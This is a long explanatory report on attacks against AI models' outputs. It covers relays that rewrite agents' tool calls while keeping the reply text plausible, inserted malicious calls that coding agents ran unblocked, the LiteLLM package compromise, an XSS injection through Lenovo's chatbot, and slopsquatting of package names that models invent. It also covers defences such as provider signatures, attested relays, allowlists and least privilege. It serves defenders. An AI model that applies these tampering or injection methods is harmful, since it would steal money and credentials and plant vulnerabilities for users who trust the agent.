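ECC is worth turning on despite GPUThor. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000 it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. But it corrects every isolated flip, and the GPU counts these corrections, so an administrator can look for a sudden rise as evidence of an attacker's failed attempts. *GPUThor* warns that this counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors, so an administrator has to check it often.

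GPUHammer's attack on a victim's model requires the attacker and victim to have data in the same memory bank, so keeping their data in separate banks prevents the attack. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature does this by dividing a card's memory among its users, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode does it by giving the whole GPU to one customer. A memory manager can also make it harder for an attacker to place weights on a weak cell by waiting before it reuses released memory or by reusing it in an unpredictable order.

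Separating customers does not help when a customer runs the malicious program themselves. GPUThor's attack with ECC enabled assumed a computer with only one customer, where an unprivileged program took over the machine. A bank that rents an entire GPU is still exposed if it runs an untrustworthy plug-in on it.

### Does data-centre memory resist Rowhammer?

The most powerful data-centre GPUs use HBM, a stacked type of memory, whereas the A6000 uses GDDR6. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100 and GPUThor found none on the A30, both of which have HBM. GPUThor also found none on the A10, L4, L40 and several newer workstation cards, though it tested only one gigabyte of memory on each.

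These results are encouraging, but they only show that particular attacks failed. GPUThor reports 22 flips on an A6000 using GPUHammer's method and 57,247 on the same card using its own. Judging the card by the first number would have badly underestimated the risk. Cards with no flips so far may have sturdier memory cells or a different form of target row refresh that nobody has yet bypassed.

Newer hardware adds further protection. Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so one customer's hammering is less likely to crash other customers' work. HBM3 and GDDR7 memory correct some errors inside the chip, which repairs isolated flips and hides them from an attacker. This makes weak cells harder to find, but groups of flips can still defeat the correction. DDR5 main memory has the same kind of correction, and researchers have already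 flipped bits in it.

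## Changing a response between the model and its user

In nearly all the attacks so far, the model computed the wrong answer. An attacker at the output level instead changes a correct answer on its way to the user. For the bank's payment screen, that meant overwriting a score of 0.731 with 0.2. For an agent, the tool call is the most useful target, and the operator of a relay between the agent and the model provider is among the people best placed to overwrite it.

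### Two encrypted connections with plaintext between them

People use relays because one account gives them models from many providers, often at a lower price or from a country that a provider doesn't serve, and because the relay can switch to another provider when one fails. Adding a relay usually only requires changing a web address in the agent's settings. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of 25 widely used agents and chat programs accept either a custom address or the user's own key.

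Applications protect their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts data between two endpoints and makes any change in transit detectable. If an agent connects directly to a model provider, those endpoints are the agent and the provider, and someone on the network between them cannot read or alter the response.

A user who adds a relay makes it a TLS endpoint. The agent opens a TLS connection to the relay, which decrypts the request, reads which model the user wants and picks a provider account. The relay then opens a second TLS connection to the provider and sends the request on. The provider encrypts its response for the relay, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the agent. Both connections work as designed, but Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the relay holds the entire exchange as plaintext between them.

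Stricter certificate checks don't help, because they only confirm that the agent has reached the relay its owner chose. That relay may forward requests through others. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller, which buys from an aggregator, which uses a large commercial relay, which passes the request to the company running the model. The developer configured only the reseller's address and can't see the rest of the chain. Any of these services can alter the response, and the others can't detect the change.

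### A tool call rewritten after an honest answer

Luo and colleagues write a response as

r = (x, c),

where x is the text a person reads and c is the part that the agent's software executes, such as a tool call. Running it is exec(c). Let auth(c) = 1 mean that the chosen model really produced c. On a direct connection to an honest provider this is always true, so agents' developers had little reason to test for it. With a relay in the path it may be false, but the agent still computes exec(c) without checking auth(c).

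Suppose the bank's clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice of 400. The model answers correctly. Its text x announces the payment to the supplier, and its tool call c is pay(account A, 400). The relay replaces A with an account of its own, which gives c′ = pay(account B, 400), and delivers r′ = (x, c′). The agent's software finds a known tool with arguments of the right type and runs it. The clerk reads a sentence that was true of c and is false of c′. In general, the attacker wants

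exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r),

where view stands for everything the user inspects afterwards. The supplier will eventually complain, but by then the money has gone.

A relay can also add a tool call to the ones the model produced, or replace a package name in an install command with a similar name that the attacker has registered. It can change the field that indicates whether the model has finished, so that the agent carries on working. If the altered action no longer fits the text, the relay can use the customer's own key to send the draft back to the same model and have it reword everything except c′, so that the new text comes from the model. This extra call roughly doubles the tokens used for that turn, so a customer who tracks token use closely might notice it.

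### Patches that pass the public tests

Luo and colleagues tested how much a user would notice when the agent writes software. They built the attack into new-api, a popular open-source relay, and used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks were real bug fixes in Django, a web framework, and programming problems from the APPS collection. Each task had public tests, which a developer would normally rely on, and a hidden test for a security weakness. The relay left most of the model's code unchanged but altered one edit to introduce the weakness.

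| Condition | Django: passed public tests | Django: failed security test | APPS: passed public tests | APPS: failed security test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Relay alters the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Relay alters the response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

The 99.7% in the last column covers only solutions that passed the public tests. Of all APPS tasks, 72.6% ended with the weakness in place, and about 62% both had the weakness and passed. The pass rate was only three points lower than with no attack, so a developer watching the public tests would have seen almost no sign of it.

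The Django result is weaker than Luo and colleagues' summary suggests. They report a 69.0% success rate with the public tests still passing, but only 51.7% of the attacked patches passed those tests, so the share that passed the public tests and failed the security test could be anywhere between 21% and 52%. The sample was also small, with 12 bug reports tried once on each model. The researchers had started with 18 and kept those where a suitable edit was possible, so the rate doesn't show how often an attacker would find one.

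One of the Django cases shows how small the edit can be. The model's code called a function that makes untrusted text safe to display on a web page. The relay replaced it with a function that only marks the text as already safe, which lets an attacker run scripts in other visitors' browsers. The relay left the description of the function above that line unchanged. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applied the edit, ran the unit tests, which all passed, and reported that the fix was verified. The same thing happened with all five models.

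### Why the comparison with prompt injection is unequal

The attack also works outside programming. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), where agents play ten professional roles, the altered response led the agent to take the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks on average. Prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% of tasks when the attacker wrote to the model directly and in 28.1% when the instruction came through a tool's output. On AgentDojo, the relay succeeded 72.5% of the time, and the agent still completed the user's own task in 50.3% of cases.

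This comparison shows that a provider can make its model much more resistant to prompt injection without making its responses any harder to alter. It doesn't show that relay tampering is a better attack in general, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Prompt injection has to work on a model that its developers trained to refuse, while a relay changes the answer after the model has given it, so the model's training can't prevent the change. The attacks also require different access. Anyone can send an email with hidden instructions, but only someone who runs or has broken into a relay can rewrite a response.

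A relay's attack is sometimes more effective when it alters the request instead of the response. On ASB, altering the request worked more often, in 98.9% of tasks, but on APPS it never worked.

Defences against injection also miss changes that a relay makes to the model's response. CaMeL keeps outside text from choosing an agent's actions, but it runs a program that the model wrote and the relay delivered. When the relay added its own action to that program, the attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 50.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a defence.

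### What coding agents execute

A rewritten tool call does harm only if the agent runs it. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in July whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) would run such calls. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, including commands that steal passwords, edits that introduce bugs and installations of harmful packages. They recorded the agents working on three real programming tasks, then replayed the model's responses with one malicious call inserted at a random turn.

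The insertions had four levels of subtlety. The crudest replaced the whole response with the malicious call, while others added the call to the genuine ones or rewrote the explanation to match it. The most elaborate generated a new response, token by token, from a blend of the model's normal predictions and its predictions when told to include the call. None of the agents blocked any of the calls at any level.

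The agents' more cautious settings didn't help either. In its planning mode, Claude Code is supposed to read files without changing anything, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, and the relay inserted its call after the model had followed them. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests went through the same relay. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so the result doesn't apply to users who read every command before approving it.

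The insertions barely affected the work the user had asked for. The simplest kind reduced the share of tasks Claude Code completed by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which model it used. These figures are rough because they come from only three tasks.

### Checks on the user's own computer

A user can try to catch a bad tool call before it runs. Fu and colleagues tested an allowlist, which permits downloads only from listed sites and installs only listed packages. It stopped between 30.8% and 44.1% of the malicious calls. They also had a second model review calls over a direct connection that avoided the relay. This review stopped 39.1% to 64.4% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and the kind of insertion. Between 9% and 53% of the calls the reviewers blocked were harmless. File edits made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls and never triggered a review.

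Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested a similar allowlist that blocked every attack and only 1% of harmless commands. Their result probably differs from Fu and colleagues' because the attacks were different. The allowlist acts only on downloads and installations, so all the attacks it blocked must have been of those kinds, whereas Fu and colleagues included bugs written straight into files. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the allowlist and put the harmful program on a permitted site, and this attack succeeded every time.

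Software that looks for suspicious content does even worse when the altered action is plausible. The best detector Luo and colleagues tried, which flags text that a language model assigns low probability, caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the Django ones, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Such detectors check whether an action looks harmful, but pay(account B, 400) looks no more harmful than pay(account A, 400). The agent needs information about which one the model produced to tell them apart.

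### Relays caught injecting code

The experiments above used relays that the researchers ran themselves. To find out what other people's relays do, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Their method, described in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, was to send a coding agent's tasks through each relay, execute every returned tool call in an isolated environment, and watch for unexpected network connections and file changes. They counted a relay as malicious only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or package under an attacker's control.

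Nine of the 428 relays did this, one paid and eight free. Two of the nine did it only when certain triggers were met. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a short test would have found nothing. The other altered only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking, and only for projects in the programming languages Rust or Go. The true count may be higher than nine, because other relays may have had triggers that the tests never set off.

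Sending traffic through 17 of the free relays also led to someone using a cloud password that the researchers had planted in it, and one relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. These thefts are breaches of confidentiality, but an operator willing to steal a password is probably willing to alter a command too.

Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured relays as decoys. Other people found them and built them into their own relay chains, which brought in 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of these, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay would not have needed to disguise the commands it inserted.

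### A later test that found no injections

In October 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They asked for code and installation instructions, screened the 3,332 responses for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and read every response the screening flagged. They confirmed no injections. If the responses were independent and the screening perfect, the true injection rate would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence, though neither assumption quite holds.

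In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the requests told the model not to use tools. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay. The official services returned none. The calls named a dummy tool that does nothing, and the researchers didn't run them. A relay might have added the calls, dropped the instruction on the way to the model, or made an error while converting between formats. In the second round, 11 to 18 days after the first, no relay returned any such calls.

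The two studies' results can't be combined into nine malicious relays out of 448, because the studies sampled different services and sent different kinds of requests. Liu and colleagues drew mostly on Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of their relays were free. Wu and colleagues chose services with an English interface that accept a credit card or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States. An agent working through a long task with passwords in view gives a malicious relay much more to exploit than a single harmless question does, and the trigger that activated only in unsupervised Rust or Go sessions could not have fired in the later test. Liu and colleagues also counted relays, while the figure of 3,332 is a number of responses.

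The two results don't contradict each other either. If 2.1% of relays injected code, as in the larger sample, a random set of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. The later study is therefore only weak evidence that the problem has gone away, and it can't show that better-known services are safer. Neither sample was random, so nobody knows what share of all relays, or of all relay traffic, is affected.

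### Different answers under the same model name

A relay can also send a request to a different model and return that model's response unaltered. An operator who charges for Claude Opus 5 but sends some requests to a cheaper model keeps the difference. This breaches integrity even if every answer is honest, because the user is relying on a model they didn't choose.

Wu and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking each relay 25 questions five times and comparing its accuracy with that of the official service. They chose questions that the real model usually gets right and cheaper models tend to miss. In the first round, seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed significantly from the official service on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large between the two price groups would arise by chance about 7% of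 the time. Six relays differed in both rounds. The worst answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly in the first round, while the official service answered all of them correctly.

Lower accuracy doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model, because relays often add their own instructions, which can change answers a great deal. In an early trial, the official Claude Opus 5 answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when told to refuse if it didn't know, and 20 of 40 without that instruction. Caching and different settings can also affect answers. One relay's mistakes do look like substitution. In the second round, its version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes answered a question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature correctly and sometimes responded that the prize had not been awarded yet, as if part of the traffic went to an older model.

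Passing the test doesn't prove that a relay's operator is honest either. Wu and colleagues simulated a dishonest operator by mixing answers from official models. When a quarter of the answers presented as GPT-6 Astra's came from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test detected the substitution in only 4% of simulations. When half came from Luna, it detected the substitution in 78%.

Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for identical requests. Hidden instructions or inflated counting could explain the difference. For one of the five, the researchers could compare the bill with the account balance, which showed that the customer was paying for the extra tokens.

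### The LiteLLM compromise

A company can avoid strangers' relays by running its own. LiteLLM is an open-source program for this, with more than 95 million downloads a month according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation with fixed versions of its components.

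Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran without requiring a particular version. A compromised copy of the scanner could read the passwords LiteLLM used to publish its releases. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also traces the campaign to the compromise of Trivy on 19 March. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. The account from LiteLLM's executives is more likely to be right because it is more specific and fits Datadog's timeline.

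The malicious code searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. None of these accounts reports that it altered a model's output. It could have done more than steal secrets, because the attackers had put it in the file that runs the relay, and Trend Micro found that it also installed a backdoor for running further programs. Liu and colleagues cite the incident as an example of large-scale tool-call rewriting, which the attackers were in a position to do, but the documented damage is theft. Luo and colleagues likewise treat the case as malicious code in a relay's software, separate from response tampering.

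### Signing tool calls at the provider

Email had a similar problem, since messages pass through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail system signs parts of each message, and the recipient's system checks the signature, no matter how many servers the message passed through. Luo and colleagues adapted this idea to tool calls in a system called sign-c.

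It adds a gateway at the provider and a small program, called a shim, on the user's computer. For a request q and a tool call c, in turn t of session s, the gateway computes

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

and signs it with the provider's secret key. H is a cryptographic hash. The shim works out b again from the request it sent and the response it received, and lets the agent act only if the signature is valid for that value. In the clerk's case, pay(account B, 400) has a different hash from pay(account A, 400), so the check fails and no money moves. Including the session and turn stops a relay from replaying an old, genuine tool call. The hash of the request exposes changes made on the way to the model.

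Honest relays reformat messages, for instance by listing the amount before the account, which would invalidate a signature over the exact bytes. The function κ therefore reduces a message to what determines the agent's actions, namely the tools called, their arguments and order, and the field that indicates whether the model has finished. Reordering the fields doesn't change κ(c), but changing an account number does.

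A relay could also remove the signature and try to pass the message off as coming from a provider that doesn't sign. To prevent this, the shim has to learn in advance which providers sign and what their public keys are, through a channel the relay doesn't control. It can fetch them directly from the provider's website, or the shim's developers can build them in, but neither method protects a user who gets the shim from the relay's operator.

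In tests, sign-c rejected all 353 altered APPS responses and all 58 altered Django ones. It accepted all 694 genuine AgentDojo responses, so it probably rejects fewer than about 0.4% of genuine responses in that kind of traffic. The relay in these tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. Luo and colleagues didn't test relays that also translate between providers' formats, as many do. Signing, checking and optional encryption added 2.97 milliseconds to a response that typically took 17.8 seconds, an increase of 0.0167%.

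The signature doesn't cover x, so a relay can still change what a person reads. It also doesn't cover code that an agent extracts from ordinary text, unless developers extend κ to include it. It shows only that the provider sent a tool call, so it doesn't protect against calls the model produced because of a prompt injection.

Sign-c's main weakness is that it depends on providers, who have not adopted anything like it. Liu and colleagues proposed a similar signature in April and knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. Wu and colleagues found that the relays they tested in October supported neither signatures nor attestation, the other main remedy.

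### Relays that prove which software they run

Attestation is evidence, signed by a computer's hardware, of exactly which software the computer is running. Xie and colleagues used it to build AEGIS, a relay whose operator can't read or change the messages passing through. The part that handles plaintext runs in an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even its owner can't look into. Everything else, including customer accounts and billing, stays on the operator's ordinary system.

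Before using the relay, a customer reviews the enclave's published source code, builds it and records the hash of the resulting program. At the start of each session, a small client on the customer's computer sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing that number, the hash of the software it is running and the hash of its TLS certificate. The random number shows that the attestation is fresh, and the certificate hash shows that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. If anything doesn't match, the client sends no request. Otherwise, the enclave forwards the client's request unchanged to one of a fixed list of providers and returns the response unchanged.

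Unlike a provider's signature, AEGIS protects the text as well as the tool call. It also hides passwords in the request from the relay's operator. It protects a response as it arrives, which matters because some agents act before they have received all of it. AEGIS added 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, including 2.0 from the enclave, and 183 milliseconds to a four-megabyte message.

The customer has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have broken into enclaves of other designs. The customer also relies on the authorities that issue web certificates, which the enclave uses to recognise the provider. Attestation shows which code is running but not whether the code can be trusted, so someone has to read it. Xie and colleagues kept the critical part to 851 lines to make this feasible. When they planted ten flaws in it, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, but a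 well-hidden flaw could still be missed. The operator can also see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a response, and other researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns.

AEGIS works without help from model providers, but it protects only one link in the chain. If the attested relay passes a request to an ordinary relay, the ordinary relay has access to the plaintext. A provider's signature, by contrast, can be checked across the whole chain. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS as a prototype on Amazon's cloud. A few companies already sell access through attested relays, but according to Xie and colleagues, these do more processing inside the enclave and let customers verify it only after sending their data. AEGIS helps only customers who refuse to use relays without it, because a dishonest operator has no reason to install it.

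## How receiving systems and people are led to act on a bad output

A valid signature on a tool call shows that the call reached the agent unchanged, but running it may still do harm. Whether it does depends on the program that runs or stores the output, or the person who reads it.

Many outputs are names for things stored elsewhere, such as a bank account, a software package or a web page. The receiving system looks up the name in a directory and acts on whatever entry it finds there at the time. An attacker can overwrite the name after the model has produced it, or steer the model into producing a harmful name or piece of code. They can also change the directory entry without changing the name, so a provider's signature on the name stays valid.

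### Results overwritten in storage or on screen

OWASP's entry on output integrity attacks gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that uses a model to diagnose diseases. An attacker with access to the model's output changes the diagnoses, so patients get the wrong treatment and may die. A relay could change a diagnosis in transit, but an attacker could also change it after it arrives, either in the patient's record or in the program that displays it. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent these later changes. A signature stored with the diagnosis would expose a changed record when the viewer program checked it, but it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled that program.

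Attackers of conventional software have hidden sabotage and theft by controlling what operators see. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, replayed recordings of normal readings to the operators while it interfered with the equipment. In 2016, thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank with the help of malware that deleted records of the fraudulent transfers and tampered with the printed confirmations. No machine-learning model produced the results in either case, but the same method would work on a model's score, because an attacker can overwrite a result without knowing how the system computed it.

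### When a program runs the model's answer

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers software that passes a model's output to another component without checking it. This is dangerous when the component treats some text as instructions. A browser runs scripts in a page, a database runs the query it receives, and a shell (the program that executes typed commands) treats certain punctuation as the start of a new command. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that users can influence a model's output through their prompts, so an application that trusts the output may let them use functions they should not have access to.

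In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews disclosed a flaw of this kind in Lena, the customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website. They asked Lena a product question and told it to format the answer as a web page with an image. The answer contained an image that could not load and an instruction for the browser to send its cookies to the researchers' server when loading failed. Lenovo's system stored the answer in the conversation history. When the researchers asked to speak to a person, a support employee opened the conversation, and the employee's browser treated the stored answer as part of the page and followed the instruction. An attacker could have used the stolen cookies to take over the employee's session in the support system. Lenovo fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

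Software can prevent this by encoding the output before displaying it. Encoding replaces the characters that open an HTML tag with codes for the same characters, so the browser shows them as text. The existing protection against SQL injection also works for values that go into a database.

Neither method helps when the whole output is meant to be code, such as a database query or a shell command. The receiving system then has to limit what the code can do. For example, if a model only answers questions about a database, a read-only account would prevent its queries from changing records.

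### Package names that models invent

A package is a bundle of ready-made code. Developers install one by giving its name to a program that fetches it from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and upload malicious code, and the next developer or agent to follow the model's suggestion installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Anyone with an email address can register a package for free, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

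In the largest measurement, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025), 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code. The code referred to packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these references were to names that were not in the registries. These included 205,474 different invented names.

An attacker needs invented names that models produce repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. This also explains why making the models choose more probable tokens did not help, because the invented name was often the model's most probable answer. Only 19% of the invented names, though, came from more than one model.

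In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, with and without retrieved reference material in the prompt.

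| Study | Models | Share of named packages that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial, to early 2024 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open, to early 2024 | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five newer models | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, Python | 24.7% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | The same, with retrieval | 11.5% |

The best models have hardly improved since 2024. The lowest rate of invented package names in the newer group, 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the older study. Open models are no longer always worse, since DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 4.80%, but small ones still invent many names. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the packages it named.

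The rates are not exactly comparable because the two studies collected package names differently. Only about 7% of the outputs in the older study contained an install command, so Spracklen and colleagues got most names by asking the model which packages its code or the task required. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements. His rates are about a fifth lower than in an earlier version of his paper, partly because he had at first counted some correct import statements as errors when a Python package and the module imported from it had different names.

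All five of the newer models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of them could therefore reach customers of several providers, if the registry allows the registration. PyPI's security team and the company Socket reviewed an earlier, longer list and found that an outsider could register 53 of the names.

Agents also invent the addresses of software projects. On GitHub, a project's address includes its owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an agent to download it, so the agent may guess. For *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) registered a wrong owner name that agents were likely to guess and put a project containing instructions there. Coding assistants downloaded this project in 35% to 100% of runs and followed the instructions in 20% to 65%. A wrong address only puts the attacker's text in front of the model, and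 the model still has to follow the injected instructions for the attack to work, whereas a malicious package can run as soon as someone installs it. Each rate comes from only 20 runs, and the researchers concentrated on a project for which models tend to guess the wrong owner.

### Signs of real abuse

The first convincing test was harmless. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. He registered the name in January 2024 and saw 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated copying and scanning cannot explain that many, since one security researcher reports that an unused package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and none afterwards. But some of the downloads may not have come from people following a model's advice, because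 the Chinese company Alibaba had put the wrong install command in the instructions for one of its public projects.

There is less evidence of malicious use. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* describes an npm package called unused-imports, which contained malware and had a name that a model could easily produce when asked for the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. The security company Aikido, which published the article, says it can't prove what the attacker intended. npm has since blocked the package.

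OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports a campaign of 788 packages, all carrying the same malware. The article says the names "appear" to be slopsquatting names or randomly generated, but gives no evidence that any model suggests them. The campaign shows that an attacker can register hundreds of names in two days, which large-scale slopsquatting requires, but registering them is not itself slopsquatting.

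To measure abuse, Churilov took package names that models had invented and checked what happened to them. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, and one of the 25 packages contained malware. The other registrations may have been harmless, since researchers also reserve names to keep attackers out, but he did not inspect most of the packages. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malware.

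From these figures, the risk to one developer appears small, although an attacker who targets everyone using these models can still expect victims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a package in 2.75% of its answers, so a developer who asks it 50 questions can expect one or two invented names. If registered names come up as often as other invented names, the chance that one appears in those 50 answers is about 1.5%, and most registered names may be harmless.

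An agent that repeats official documentation accurately can still install an attacker's code. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI agents through their documentation. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, researchers found that these files on 120 domains referred to names nobody had claimed. When the researchers registered a package name from such documentation, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

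### Citations and links that make an answer look reliable

People may judge a chatbot's answer by its sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers with no, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

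An attacker who controls a relay can add a respectable source to a false answer, or keep a link's visible text and change its destination. If the chatbot searches the web, an attacker can also publish a page designed for it to find and cite. The citation is then accurate in that the page contains the claim, so software that only compares the answer with the cited page will find nothing wrong.

Attackers can exploit invented web addresses in the same way as invented packages. In 2025 the internet security company Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 models where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains, 33 of which did not belong to the brand. Most of those 33 were unregistered, parked or inactive, so a fraudster might have been able to acquire some of them and put up a false login page. A correct link can also become dangerous if the domain expires and somebody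 else buys it, as happened with the image datasets whose expired domains researchers bought.

### Outputs that come back as data

An output can do further damage when somebody stores it and a person or a model later treats it as fact. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the npm package name react-codeshift, which a model had apparently invented by combining the names of two real tools. The name first appeared in October 2025, in a batch of 47 model-written "skills", which are instruction files that agents load for particular tasks. Other developers copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories, including a Japanese translation, though none was a major project.

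Eriksen registered the name himself with an empty package. After the first day, it was still downloaded one to four times on most days. He attributes these downloads to agents following the skill files, though he infers this from the pattern because download counts don't identify who is downloading. If he is right, the agents took the name from their instructions, which repeated an earlier model's mistake, and didn't have to invent it themselves.

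The same loop can affect training. Spracklen and other researchers later developed a way to train models not to invent packages, using the registry to decide which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name before this check, the training treats the malicious package as a correct answer. Churilov's 1.1% suggests that this would happen to few names, but they would be names that someone had already taken an interest in.

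For the bank, feedback could turn an attack on outputs into an attack on parameters. Suppose the bank treats every undisputed payment as legitimate and retrains its screen on those records. A fraudster makes very unusual payments between accounts they control and overwrites the scores so that the payments go through. Nobody disputes the payments, so the bank adds them to its training data wrongly labelled as legitimate. By the earlier calculation, after six such records the retrained model would let these payments through, and the fraudster could stop overwriting scores.

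The bank can break this loop by recording the source of each label and not training on labels that come from the model's own decisions. For agents with long-term memory, OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the source and author of each entry. An operator can then find and remove everything that came from a bad source, although the log does not show whether an entry is true.

### What format, range and name checks catch

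A strict output format fixes which fields an output may have and what type of value each may hold. It would have stopped Lena's answer if the page had accepted only plain text. It cannot stop the relay's altered payment, because pay(account B, 400) has the same format as pay(account A, 400).

A format can also limit an output to values on a list. *PackMonitor* (2026) does this for package names while the model is writing, aiming to eliminate invented ones. Such methods generally give zero probability to any token that cannot continue a name on the list. The protection depends on which names the list contains. A list of everything in the registry would include any package an attacker has already registered, which is why Spracklen and colleagues reject existence checks.

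In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) added a second check, a classifier that looks at ten features of a package's name and registry entry. Half of the names their system flagged did exist, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check alone would have passed them. Studies that count only missing names, like those in the table, leave out these errors. The test used only 300 prompts, and a low-quality lookalike isn't necessarily malicious.

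A safer list contains only packages that someone has reviewed, each with a cryptographic hash of the version they reviewed. Such a list fixes D(n) as well as n, so an attacker who takes over the name later cannot change what the agent installs. The drawback is that a person has to review every new package and update.

Range checks reject values that can't be right. Both inputs to the bank's payment screen lie between 0 and 1, so its sum lies between −2 and 1 and its score between 0.119 and 0.731. The payment system could reject an overwritten score of 0.05, but not one of 0.2, which is a possible score for some other payment. To catch that, the bank would have to recompute the score for this payment on a separate machine. This takes almost no computation for three parameters but doubles the computation needed to run a large model. Recomputing the score also wouldn't reveal a changed weight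 if both machines had loaded the same altered file.

### Limits on what an output can do

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. If the bank's agent may pay only registered suppliers, the payment to account B fails, whether a relay, a hidden instruction or a mistake produced it. The agent can still pay the right supplier twice. A daily limit of 2,000 would cap the loss at five payments of 400, so the bank could work out its maximum daily loss without knowing how an attacker might get in.

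A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code can run without reaching the rest of the computer. It can keep a malicious package away from passwords and the network, but it has to cover more than installation. The packages that OpenSourceMalware analysed did nothing when installed and attacked only when a program loaded them, which could happen during testing or on a live server. A sandbox also does not help once code leaves it. If a coding agent writes an insecure patch that passes all the tests, the developer will probably move it to a real system. A payment can't stay in a sandbox because it has to take effect outside.

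### How carefully people review

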